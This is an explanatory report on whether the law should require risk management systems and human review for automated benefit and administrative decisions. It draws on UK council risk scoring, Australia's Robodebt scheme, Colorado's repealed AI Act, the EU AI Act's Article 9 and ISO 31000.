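# Mandatory risk management for automated legal and administrative decisions, and where humans must intervene

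## Automated decisions, risk and human review

An automated decision is one that takes effect without a person first examining and approving it. Public authorities make such decisions about benefits, taxes and permits. They also use software for decision support, where it produces a score, flag, recommendation or draft that an official uses to make the decision. In the United Kingdom, the legal charity Public Law Project reports in *Public law litigation in the automated state* that its register of administrative decision-making listed 55 algorithmic tools as of 2025.

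The Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, noted in its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) that no specific legal framework governs the British state's use of automated decisions, because public law developed to hold human officials to account. It thought that building such a framework could reasonably be considered the most significant current challenge in public law. New Zealand has no overarching law either, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). Legislators can require the authority to manage the risks of its software, require human review, or both. Human review means that a person with the power to change the outcome examines the case.

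### One claim, from application to appeal

A tenant whose working hours have fallen applies online for housing benefit, a payment towards rent. The council needs to know her rent, income and savings, and who lives with her. Software can immediately fetch her wages from tax records and compare them with her form. If the figures conflict, the program must either use one of them or prompt her to explain the difference, and that choice may determine the outcome before anyone formally decides the claim.

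Since November 2017, Cherwell District Council in England has used software to rate each new benefit claim as low, medium or high risk in real time, according to its *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025). The rating determines how much evidence the claimant must produce, not whether the claim succeeds. The council cites a suggestion from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the national benefits ministry, that about 55% of claims will be rated low risk, 25% medium and 20% high. Claimants rated high risk must provide more documents and will probably wait longer for their money.

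Software may recommend an award or a refusal for an official to approve, or it may decide alone. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, automatically cancels or corrects a general housing allowance when the recipient has received a pension or a rehabilitation decision.

Software can still affect Housing Benefit claimants after an award. Under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020), a risk model estimates the value of benefit reductions that each council should be making, and councils must carry out targeted full case reviews. Selection for review does not change claimants' entitlement, but they must supply all their details again to prove it. DWP's *Housing Benefit operational information performance support and engagement* (2025) shows that the scheme was still running in 2025–26.

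A person who thinks a decision is wrong can ask the authority to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. The Law Commission observes that internal reviews settle many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do, and that appeals in some areas have a high success rate. Software can also assist with internal reviews by summarising the file for the official reviewing the decision.

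### Fixed rules and learned models

Fixed-rule software carries out instructions people wrote in advance. Suppose a scheme pays the full rent to tenants with an income of up to £200 a week and reduces the payment by 65 pence for each pound above that. A tenant with a rent of £150 and an income of £240 receives £150 − (0.65 × £40) = £124. Anyone who has the rule and the two figures can check the calculation. If a programmer types 56 instead of 65, the scheme will overpay tenants with incomes above £200 until somebody notices.

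Developers build a machine-learned model from records of past cases whose outcomes they know. A training program adjusts numerical weights until the model's predictions fit those outcomes, and the finished model gives each new case a score or a probability. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, warns in draft guidance that such predictions always carry a margin of error, because what is true of most of a group may not be true of one member. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that errors in automated processes can spread quickly to large numbers of people. Cherwell's risk score is based on historical data from local authorities and uses the claimant's age, so it partly reflects councils' past findings about other people.

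People can check scores of that kind only by comparing them with what later turned out to be true, not by redoing a sum. Reading, another English council, has used claim risk scores since June 2010. According to the minutes in Reading Borough Council's *Housing Benefit & Council Tax Support Scheme*, committee members asked whether the high-risk category contained proportionally more fraud than the low-risk one, and the responsible manager had to go away and look at the data.

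Kela does not use machine learning or statistical modelling in its automated decisions, and automates only matters it regards as indisputable. This is a sensible starting point, but fixed rules can also do harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did on a wide scale by matching two sets of income data. Kela's list of such matters includes refusing social assistance to a customer who has not sent in bank statements, if nothing else prevents automated processing. Although the statements are plainly missing, the reason may be unclear.

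According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal rules cover any program that replaces or assists an official's judgment, from simple rule-based programs to advanced AI. They do not cover programs that merely apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, or clerical checks, such as whether a claimant has filled in every mandatory field.

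### When decision support becomes the decision

Governments use the term "automated decision-making" differently. The Canadian guide includes any system that contributes to an official's decision. British data protection law is narrower, and its special rules apply only to significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out the regulator's draft test of "meaningful" human involvement. For every decision about a person, a reviewer should assess the case while the outcome can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. Spot checks do not suffice, because they leave some cases without a reviewer. Designing the software does not count either, because designers finish their work before any particular case arises.

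An official can meet the formal conditions for human review and still add very little. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that classed suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating alone. This will sometimes burden an office whose staff do check carefully, but that seems better than leaving people with automated decisions and none of the safeguards.

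### Why the law asks who decided

A statute usually gives the power to decide to a particular office-holder, so a computer that decides in that person's place needs its own legal basis. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials that a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority. It adds that the statute must name, by position or title, a person who is ultimately responsible and is legally treated as having made the decision. Britain legislated early for some benefits. *Use of computers*, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, lets a computer make the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, but it does not cover the housing benefit decisions that councils make.

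Where the law has no such provision, odd results follow. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, a taxpayer asked the tax office to cancel the interest on his debt and then received an automated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they required a mental process for a valid decision and found no evidence of one behind the letter. The tax office's later decision on the interest therefore stood. The third judge dissented, remarking that complex decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional" (quoted in Huggins, *Addressing Disconnection*, 2021). On the majority's reasoning, people cannot rely on a favourable automated letter and may have nothing to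 appeal against if an unfavourable one harms them.

Discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes according to the circumstances of the case, is a separate difficulty. Statutes often signal it with the word "may" or a standard such as "fit and proper person". Suppose a council may accept a late claim from a tenant who had a good reason for the delay. Software that rejects every claim after 30 days removes the choice the statute gave the council. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, and it can make a refusal unlawful even if an official who weighed the case would also have refused. Counsel's *Good decision making*, on welfare benefits, adds that weak human oversight may also amount to unlawful delegation of authority. Courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) advises Australian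 agencies to take independent legal advice before automating discretions.

The tenant also needs a fair hearing and reasons. She should be able to learn the council's case against her and answer it, and reasons show her which fact or rule to dispute. The £124 award above includes its reasons, but the label "high risk" gives her nothing specific to dispute. Kela at least tells people that a decision was automated, where to ask about it, and how to appeal.

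Automated decisions also complicate appeals. The Law Commission considers judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful but not its merits, poorly suited to automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that even when an official replaces the computer's decision with a new one, drafters must settle whether the new decision is open to merits review, which considers afresh what the right decision would be.

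### Managing the risk, assessing it once, and the right to a person

A risk management system is a documented, repeated process for finding, assessing, reducing and monitoring risks, with named people responsible. The international standard ISO 31000 describes one such process, from setting the context to monitoring and review.

Suppose a benefits office discovers that some employers' wage data arrive a month late. Staff estimate how often this happens and how much it harms tenants, and choose a risk treatment. They can avoid the risk by no longer using those data to decide claims, reduce it by asking tenants to confirm the figure, share it through a contract that makes the data supplier pay for corrections, or accept it. A named person must answer for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. Staff measure again some months later.

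An impact assessment covers part of risk management at one moment, typically before launch. Canadian departments must update theirs when they significantly modify a system, for instance by extending it to a different group of clients, but not for routine maintenance. If employers start reporting wages differently, however, a system becomes less accurate without being modified, and only continued monitoring will reveal that. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's checklist therefore lists a risk assessment, a privacy assessment, and ongoing monitoring and review separately.

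The right to human review, by contrast, belongs to the individual affected by a decision. In the United Kingdom, the rule on wholly automated significant decisions changed on 5 February 2026 from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime with safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The person affected has to know about them and use them. A successful challenge corrects one tenant's award but may leave the faulty rule in place for the next. A risk management system might remove the fault for everyone and still give the tenant nobody to talk to, so neither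 duty replaces the other.

### Before, during and after the decision

People can intervene at three points. The first is before the software decides any claim, when they choose its rules and data, test it, and decide whether to switch it on. Kela's record of its housing-allowance automation, *Automatiskt beslut om indragning eller rättelse av allmänt bostadsbidrag*, names the head of unit who decided to switch it on and gives the starting date, 9 May 2022. Errors that staff catch at this stage never reach a tenant, but staff are not yet looking at an actual tenant's circumstances.

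While the system runs, an official can examine a single claim before the result takes effect, or monitor results across many claims and stop the software if refusals suddenly jump. The EDPS regards this as the most important time for oversight, because a person can still prevent the harm. It suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. Someone has to build this handover to an official into the system, because software has no general ability to detect cases it cannot handle.

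Reconsideration, appeal and audit take place after the decision. An audit can expose a fault that no single appeal would reveal, and the agency can then trace and correct the other cases. By then, the tenant may have fallen behind with her rent. The original decision also remains automated, because under the ICO's draft test a person who looks at a case only when someone complains has not taken part in the decision. The EDPS treats human oversight as one of several complementary safeguards and warns organisations against using it to excuse defective software.

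### The benefits office example

To illustrate these choices, suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 housing-benefit claims a year. Software makes the first decision on every claim and gets 4,000 wrong, which is 4% of claims, or about 77 a week. A decision is wrong if its outcome differs from the one the law requires on the true facts, whether the tenant receives too little, too much or nothing.

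The office does not know which 4,000 claims were decided wrongly. If staff checked 1,000 claims at random and caught every error, they could expect to correct about 40 and leave about 3,960 uncorrected, although they would have a fair estimate of the error rate. These figures are hypothetical, and later sections use them in calculations.

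## Should the law require a risk management system?

A country that wants the invented benefits office to make fewer than 4,000 wrong decisions a year has broadly four options. The legislature can pass a statute requiring the office to run a risk management system. The government can instead issue a binding internal rule, as Canada's has for federal departments. The legislature can give each tenant a right to notice and human review, and let the office decide how to manage its software. Or the country can rely on voluntary standards.

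### What each option can catch

Suppose that late wage data from employers cause 1,000 of the 4,000 errors, and that the other 3,000 have many small causes. Suppose also that 5% of tenants with a wrong decision ask for a review, and that reviewers correct all of those decisions. If the law requires only a right to review, reviewers correct 200 errors and 3,800 remain. If it requires only a risk management system, and that system finds and repairs the wage-data fault, the repair prevents 1,000 errors and 3,000 remain. If the law requires both, reviewers also correct 150 of those 3,000, which leaves 2,850. The percentages are hypothetical, but more than a quarter of the affected tenants would have to ask for a review before reviewers corrected more errors than the repair prevents, and tenants whom the software has overpaid are especially unlikely to ask.

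A statute and an internal rule can contain the same words but differ in who can change and enforce them. Ministers can usually relax an internal rule without going to parliament, and a tenant normally cannot sue to enforce it. It applies only to bodies that the government directs, so it may not cover local councils and will not cover courts. But an internal rule is quicker to write and amend, which matters when the software changes every year. A statute can cover councils, give a regulator power to demand documents, and bind ministers even if they would prefer not to know about the risks.

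Voluntary standards help an office that already wants to find its faults, but they offer little protection when an office is under pressure to save money, as the Australian department behind Robodebt was.

### How Robodebt worked

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of social security. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department invited her to prove that she had not under-reported her earnings, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). If she could not, it demanded the money back. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year.

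A student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the calculation shows $500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, she faces a debt of 0.5 × $400 × 13 = $2,600, although she owes nothing. An expert report for the later royal commission, summarised on Austaxpolicy, identified students as a group for whom averaging was unlikely to be accurate, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

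Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payroll records. The online process dropped that step and required recipients to find payslips that might be five years old. If they did not, the system used the average.

### The warnings

In November 2014, before the scheme was approved, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The royal commission found no evidence that DSS passed the advice to DHS at the time, but it found that the DHS manager responsible knew by March 2015 that DSS considered averaging unlawful. On 25 March, a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption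 Commission found that the manager had intentionally misled DSS officers while the proposal was being prepared.

Public criticism had grown by the end of 2016, and DHS paused the scheme in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry and concluded that April that the scheme was consistent with the legislation. The anti-corruption body found that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the inquiry. According to the royal commission, she did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. They later received it with a false explanation and a newer, more favourable advice whose author had been under pressure. The Ombudsman's office did not get independent legal advice. The Canberra Times quotes the royal commission as saying the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

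The first tier of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal also ruled against income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. DHS stopped the practice only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law.

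### The bill

The Australian government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,070 each, according to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten, partly through private debt collectors. Class members told the court of hardship, anxiety and shame at being called welfare cheats, and one mother said that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt he did not owe.

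The government promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further $112 million. Evidence from the royal commission then undermined that settlement. In the catchwords to his judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". On 23 June 2026 he approved a new settlement with another $475 million in compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share (The New Daily, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026). The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so much of it appears to be money the government never collected.

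### Would a mandatory risk process have stopped it?

A risk management system is a much better defence against ignorance than against concealment, and Robodebt involved both. The judge who approved the 2021 settlement saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and leaned towards a blunder as the explanation. Five years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found deliberate deception by two officials and cleared four other people of corruption.

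If officials didn't know that Robodebt's income averaging was unreliable, a risk management system should have revealed the problem at little expense. Staff could have applied the averaging to a few hundred old cases with payslips on file and compared the results with what people had really earned each fortnight. They would have seen differences immediately for anyone with casual work. They could also have logged each tribunal defeat as a sign of a fault in the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to the attention of senior officials.

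Concealment is a harder problem for a risk management requirement to solve. A form asking about the scheme's legal risk would have gone to people who had already helped to keep averaging out of a Cabinet document, and they seem unlikely to have filled it in candidly. Managers could not have safely left the question to the departments' own lawyers either, since Commissioner Catherine Holmes found the in-house legal teams "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes also remarked on how little interest anyone seemed to have had in whether the scheme was legal.

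Several of her recommendations address this weakness by removing the proposing department's control over the information. Budget proposals would have to state whether they need new legislation, include any legal advice on this, and record whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with it. Social services officials would have to finalise draft advice within three months or document why they hadn't, so that they could no longer leave inconvenient advice in draft indefinitely. The law would require department heads to assist the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with published business rules and algorithms, and a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Services Australia, which succeeded DHS, says the government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.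 The changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place, and the anti-corruption body considers them sufficient to prevent the same misconduct from recurring.

A duty to manage risk, without more specific requirements, would probably not have stopped the Cabinet committee from approving the scheme in March 2015. A duty to attach the legal advice, test the method on past cases and open the originals to an outside auditor would have had a far better chance, and might at least have ended the scheme in 2017, though nobody can prove this. Individual rights failed on a measurable scale. Recipients received letters and had a chance to respond, and some won their appeals, but a tribunal member could correct only the debt under appeal. First-instance decisions were not routinely published, so other recipients had no easy way to learn about successful appeals.

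### Colorado drops its duty

Colorado's legislature adopted a system-wide duty in 2024 and abandoned it before it took effect. Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, would have required organisations using high-risk AI to run a risk management programme, complete impact assessments and take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It was due to apply from 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) describes the two years before the replacement as a period of delays and unsuccessful amendments.

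Businesses had objected to the breadth of the risk management and impact assessment duties in Colorado's 2024 Act, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Governor Polis had signed the Act with reservations about its effect on the technology industry. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the AI company x.AI challenged the law and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The state's attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, and a presidential order against state AI laws added to the pressure (Lowenstein Sandler).

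The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people information and a way to object. From 1 January 2027, an organisation must give notice when automated technology will materially influence a decision about, for instance, a job, a home, insurance or public benefits. If the outcome is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review by someone who is trained, considers the primary evidence, has authority to override the decision and "does not default to the system output". This definition of human review is stricter than many. However, the organisation has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is an odd test for a benefits office because it is not a business.

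Supporters of the older duties have a good argument that discrimination is hard to detect from individual cases. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses disabled tenants twice as often as others. A refused tenant sees one letter, and even a careful reviewer sees one file. Only someone who compares refusals across thousands of claims will notice the pattern, and the new Act doesn't require anyone to do this. It does preserve liability under the state's discrimination laws, void contract terms that would shield a developer or user from paying for its own discrimination, and require both to keep records for three years. A lawsuit could therefore still expose the pattern, but only if someone already suspected it.

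The Act also has gaps for public authorities. It lists public benefits among its subjects, but its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", which arguably may not include a state agency. It excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so an agency might claim that risk scores like Cherwell's fall outside the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and for 2026–27 the legislature gave his department $46,190 to do so, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

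The repeal has not ended the litigation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that x.AI's challenge could still delay the new Act. The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure and human review by the day the Act takes effect, and those rules will determine much of what it requires in practice.

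### The European Union delays its duty

The EU kept the risk management duty in Article 9 of its AI Act but postponed it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date of the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including software that decides eligibility for public benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

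EU legislators gave mainly practical reasons for postponing the duties. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise providers. They concluded that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date could significantly increase costs. They said the aim of the duties had not changed.

The delay is defensible, since an authority that buys or builds controls before the standards exist may have to replace them, but it can harm the people affected by the decisions. The benefits office would make about 5,300 wrong decisions over the additional 16 months, and a risk management system might have prevented some of them. The wait can be longer for software already in use. If a system type was lawfully on the market before the deadline, its provider can keep supplying it without meeting the new requirements,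 as long as its design stays the same. For systems that public authorities use, the AI Act as passed in 2024 set a final compliance deadline of 2 August 2030.

Colorado repealed its duties and the EU delayed its own before either set had applied, so neither legislature had evidence that its duties had failed. The repeal and the delay show how much resistance and preparation such a law involves, but not whether it would have worked.

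Although the EU's AI Act imposes the stronger duty, it would probably not have covered a scheme like Robodebt. It excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, and averaging annual income over 26 fortnights is such a rule. Colorado's new Act covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output for a decision, with exceptions for tools such as calculators, so it could cover simple arithmetic applied on a large scale. A statute on administrative decisions should follow Colorado on this point, because the simplicity of a wrong formula does not reduce the harm it does.

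### Evidence from pollution and food safety

Laws that make organisations plan for their own risks are older than AI regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compared them with two more familiar approaches. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a filter on a chimney, or set a result, such as a limit on emissions. Under management-based regulation, the regulator requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records. Food safety law works this way when it makes producers identify and monitor the points where contamination could occur.

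Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries where firms differ too much for one technical rule and where the regulator cannot easily measure the result. Both conditions hold for automated decisions. A housing benefit calculator and a parole score have little in common, and an inspector cannot tell from outside which claims an office got wrong. The firm also knows its own operations far better than the regulator does, but the same advantage lets it write an impressive plan and do very little.

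In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tested whether such plans achieve anything. During the 1990s, 14 American states had laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution, though generally not to carry out the plan. Bennear followed about 31,000 factories and compared the change in toxic releases where planning was mandatory with the change elsewhere. The planning laws reduced releases by nearly 30%, but after about six years she could no longer detect the effect.

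That is a large effect for a law about paperwork, but the evidence has limits even for the plants studied. The plants reported their own releases, so better figures may partly reflect different reporting. States also chose whether to adopt the laws, and those that did may have differed in other ways that a comparison over time does not fully account for. The effect may have faded because managers made the cheap improvements first and then ran out of them, or because the plans became routine.

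Applying the result to a benefits office requires even more caution. A factory that wastes less of a chemical buys less of it, so its manager has a financial reason to act on the plan. A benefits office, by contrast, saves money when its software underpays, and Robodebt was a savings measure from the start. Federal law also required factories in the study to publish their releases every year, which put pressure on them by letting neighbours and journalists compare them. Benefits offices seldom publish an equivalent figure for wrong automated decisions. A legislature that wants a result like Bennear's should therefore require the authority to estimate its error rate from a random sample of cases and publish it, with underpayments and wrongful refusals shown separately.

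### Can anyone trade a right against a cost?

Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, raises a deeper objection to risk regulation itself in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argues that it tends to assume the technology will be used and that the task is to reduce its harms. It works best for harms that people can count and add together, and poorly for injuries to dignity or outcomes whose wrongness is disputed. It also usually gives the injured person no claim of her own. European data protection regulators made a related point in a 2014 joint statement, saying that people's rights should not be reduced because an organisation has judged the risk to them to be low.

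Suppose extra staff checks at the benefits office would cost £500,000 a year and prevent 1,000 of the 4,000 errors, and that an average error costs the tenant £300. The office would spend £500 to prevent each £300 loss, so a manager who compares only these costs would accept the risk and decide against the checks. Yet each of those tenants is legally entitled to the right amount of housing benefit, and the software's 96% accuracy rate does not reduce that entitlement.

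Defenders of risk management can reply that every office trades accuracy against cost, whether or not anyone writes it down. No office can check every claim perfectly, and one without a risk management system still decides how many staff to employ, usually knowing less about who will be harmed by a shortage. They are right, and this is a strong reason to make the calculation openly. But the argument only supports letting an office choose how hard to look for unknown errors, not letting it leave a known error uncorrected. It also doesn't settle whether the office has legal power to act. If Australian officials had scored the 2014 advice on an ordinary risk matrix, they might have rated a successful court challenge as unlikely and the projected savings as high, and then accepted the risk while following the procedure correctly.

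A statute can prevent this by taking some matters out of the calculation. It can require a lawful basis before launch, whatever the savings, and oblige the authority to correct every wrong decision it discovers, including those about people who never complained. It can also keep the individual's right to review separate from the authority's assessment of risk. Kaminski herself argued in *Binary Governance* (2019) that algorithmic decisions need both individual rights and oversight of the whole system.

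### Cost and box-ticking

The cost objection is strongest for small councils. A council with 3,000 claims a year cannot run the same system as a national ministry, and when its only analyst is working on documents, she is not looking at claims. Sharing the work would solve part of this problem. Many councils use the same few software products, so a supplier or central body can test the common rules once, leaving each council to check its own data and local settings. The statute can also scale the duty to the potential harm, because software that can refuse a claim or demand repayment needs much more attention than software that sends reminders.

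The box-ticking objection is harder to answer. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations facing outside scrutiny become preoccupied with risks to their own reputation and produce records that will defend them later. Officials then have a reason to write down less of what worries them. Robodebt partly supports this fear, because some officials misled people who were entitled to ask about the scheme in order to protect it. Requiring the same officials to complete more forms would have done little to prevent that.

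Required documents are more useful when an official cannot complete them alone. She can write that a method is accurate, but she cannot choose the result of a comparison with 500 closed cases, and an auditor can repeat it. She can describe the legal risk as low, but readers can check that description if the legal advice must be attached to the proposal. A legislature could require only a few documents and choose ones that an outsider can check against something else. It could start with schemes that reduce people's income or demand money from them, because errors there do the most damage and the authority's financial interest gives it the least reason to find them.

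## ISO 31000 and the alternatives to it

A legislature that requires a risk management system must also define one. It can write the steps into the statute, as the EU did in Article 9 of the AI Act, or refer to a published standard. The obvious candidate is ISO 31000:2018, *Risk management — Guidelines*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body whose members are national standards organisations. ISO wrote it for all organisations, public or private, and all kinds of risk.

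### How ISO 31000 works

ISO 31000 consists of principles, a framework and a process. Under its general principles, risk management should be part of ordinary work, suit the organisation, involve the people concerned, use the best available information and change as circumstances do. Under the framework, senior people commit to risk management, give it staff and money, name who is accountable for it, and check from time to time whether the arrangements are working.

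The process is the part that staff carry out. At the benefits office, managers would first set the scope, context and criteria by deciding which software and decisions to cover, what the office is trying to achieve, which laws bind it, and how much risk it will accept. Staff would then identify risks, such as wage data that arrive a month late, and enter them in a register. Next they would analyse each risk. For example, 1,000 errors a year from late wage data, at £300 each, would cost tenants £300,000. To evaluate the risk, managers would compare that figure with their criteria and decide whether to act.

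If they do act, they choose a treatment, which means avoiding, reducing, sharing or accepting the risk. Under ISO 31000, insurance is a way of sharing it. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) describes treatment as a loop in which staff apply a measure, check how well it worked, and add another if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Throughout the process, the office should consult the people concerned, monitor the results, and record and report what it has done.

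The outcome depends heavily on the risk criteria, which managers set before anyone has examined the risks. Suppose the office tolerates up to 500 successful requests for review a year. At the 5% review rate assumed earlier, its 4,000 wrong decisions lead to only 200 successful requests. That is within the limit, so staff could carry out every later step correctly without reducing the number of wrong decisions.

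### Citing guidance in a statute

ISO 31000 contains recommendations rather than requirements, so it uses "should" instead of "shall", and ISO does not intend it for certification. An auditor can report how well an office follows the guidance, but cannot cite a requirement in it that the office has broken.

A statute that told authorities to manage risk "in accordance with ISO 31000" would be just as vague as the standard. An office could reply that it had considered each recommendation and had reasons for departing from some of them, and a court would struggle to find a breach. Legislators would do better to turn the steps they care about into duties and cite ISO 31000 only as help in carrying them out. For example, they could require the office to publish its criteria before it tests the software. The looseness does help small councils, which can follow the same guidance on a smaller scale.

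Legislators would also have to choose which edition of ISO 31000 to cite. If they cite the 2018 text, the law may eventually refer to a document that ISO has replaced. If they cite whichever edition is current, ISO, a private body, can change what the law requires without a vote in parliament.

### Risk to the office and risk to the tenant

The meaning of "risk" matters more than the wording of the duty. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are normally those of the organisation using the standard, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Article 9 covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

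These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same error. Suppose the benefits office pays out £500 million a year, and 20 of its 4,000 wrong decisions each cause a tenant to lose her home. Five of the 20 complain successfully and receive £2,000 each in compensation. This costs the office £10,000, or 0.002% of what it pays out, so a manager listing risks to the budget might reasonably omit such errors. For each of the 20 households, the error is a disaster that no later payment fully repairs.

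Some errors count as good results when measured against the office's objective of staying within budget. If 2,000 of the wrong decisions underpay tenants by £300 each and nobody challenges them, the office spends £600,000 less than it should.

ISO 31000 does not require an office to make its budget the objective. An authority can aim to pay every tenant the right amount, and the standard recommends that organisations consider their legal obligations and the views of others, as well as cost, when they choose a risk treatment. But this leaves the choice of objective to managers who have a financial reason to choose badly. A statute based on ISO 31000 should therefore specify the objective.

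### Article 9 beside ISO 31000

The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the ten paragraphs of that article of the AI Act as they stood in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires a documented and maintained risk management system for high-risk AI systems. ISO 31000 recommends something similar for the organisation as a whole. The Act places its duty on the provider, which develops a system or supplies it under its own name. A benefits office that builds its own system is the provider, but one that buys its software is usually a deployer, and its supplier has to comply with Article 9.

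Paragraph 2 of Article 9 follows the ISO 31000 process fairly closely. The provider must identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate and evaluate them, reassess when data from actual use come in, and adopt measures against them. It must repeat this work throughout the system's life and consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For instance, officials might refuse a claim because of a "high risk" flag that the provider meant only as a prompt to ask for more evidence. Article 9 has no equivalent to ISO 31000's recommendation to consult the people concerned at every stage.

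Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If the office employs too few reviewers and tenants wait six months for a reconsideration, the provider cannot fix that in the software, so the risk falls outside the article. An office that applied ISO 31000 properly would record the delay in its risk register. Covering such risks is the best reason to keep an organisation-wide process alongside rules for the product.

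Under paragraph 4, the provider must consider how the Act's requirements affect one another. Fuller logs of each decision, for example, make faults easier to trace but also store more personal data. ISO 31000 similarly recommends watching for new risks that a risk treatment creates.

The main test, in paragraph 5, is whether the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The drafters did not say who judges or by what measure, though in practice the provider will judge first. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate where appropriate, and give deployers information and, if necessary, training. ISO 31000 does not rank its treatments in this way, and one of them is insurance, which would reimburse the office without reducing the tenant's loss. The Commission's 2021 proposal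 required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Legal scholars disagree about whether the final wording lets a provider stop once further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent.

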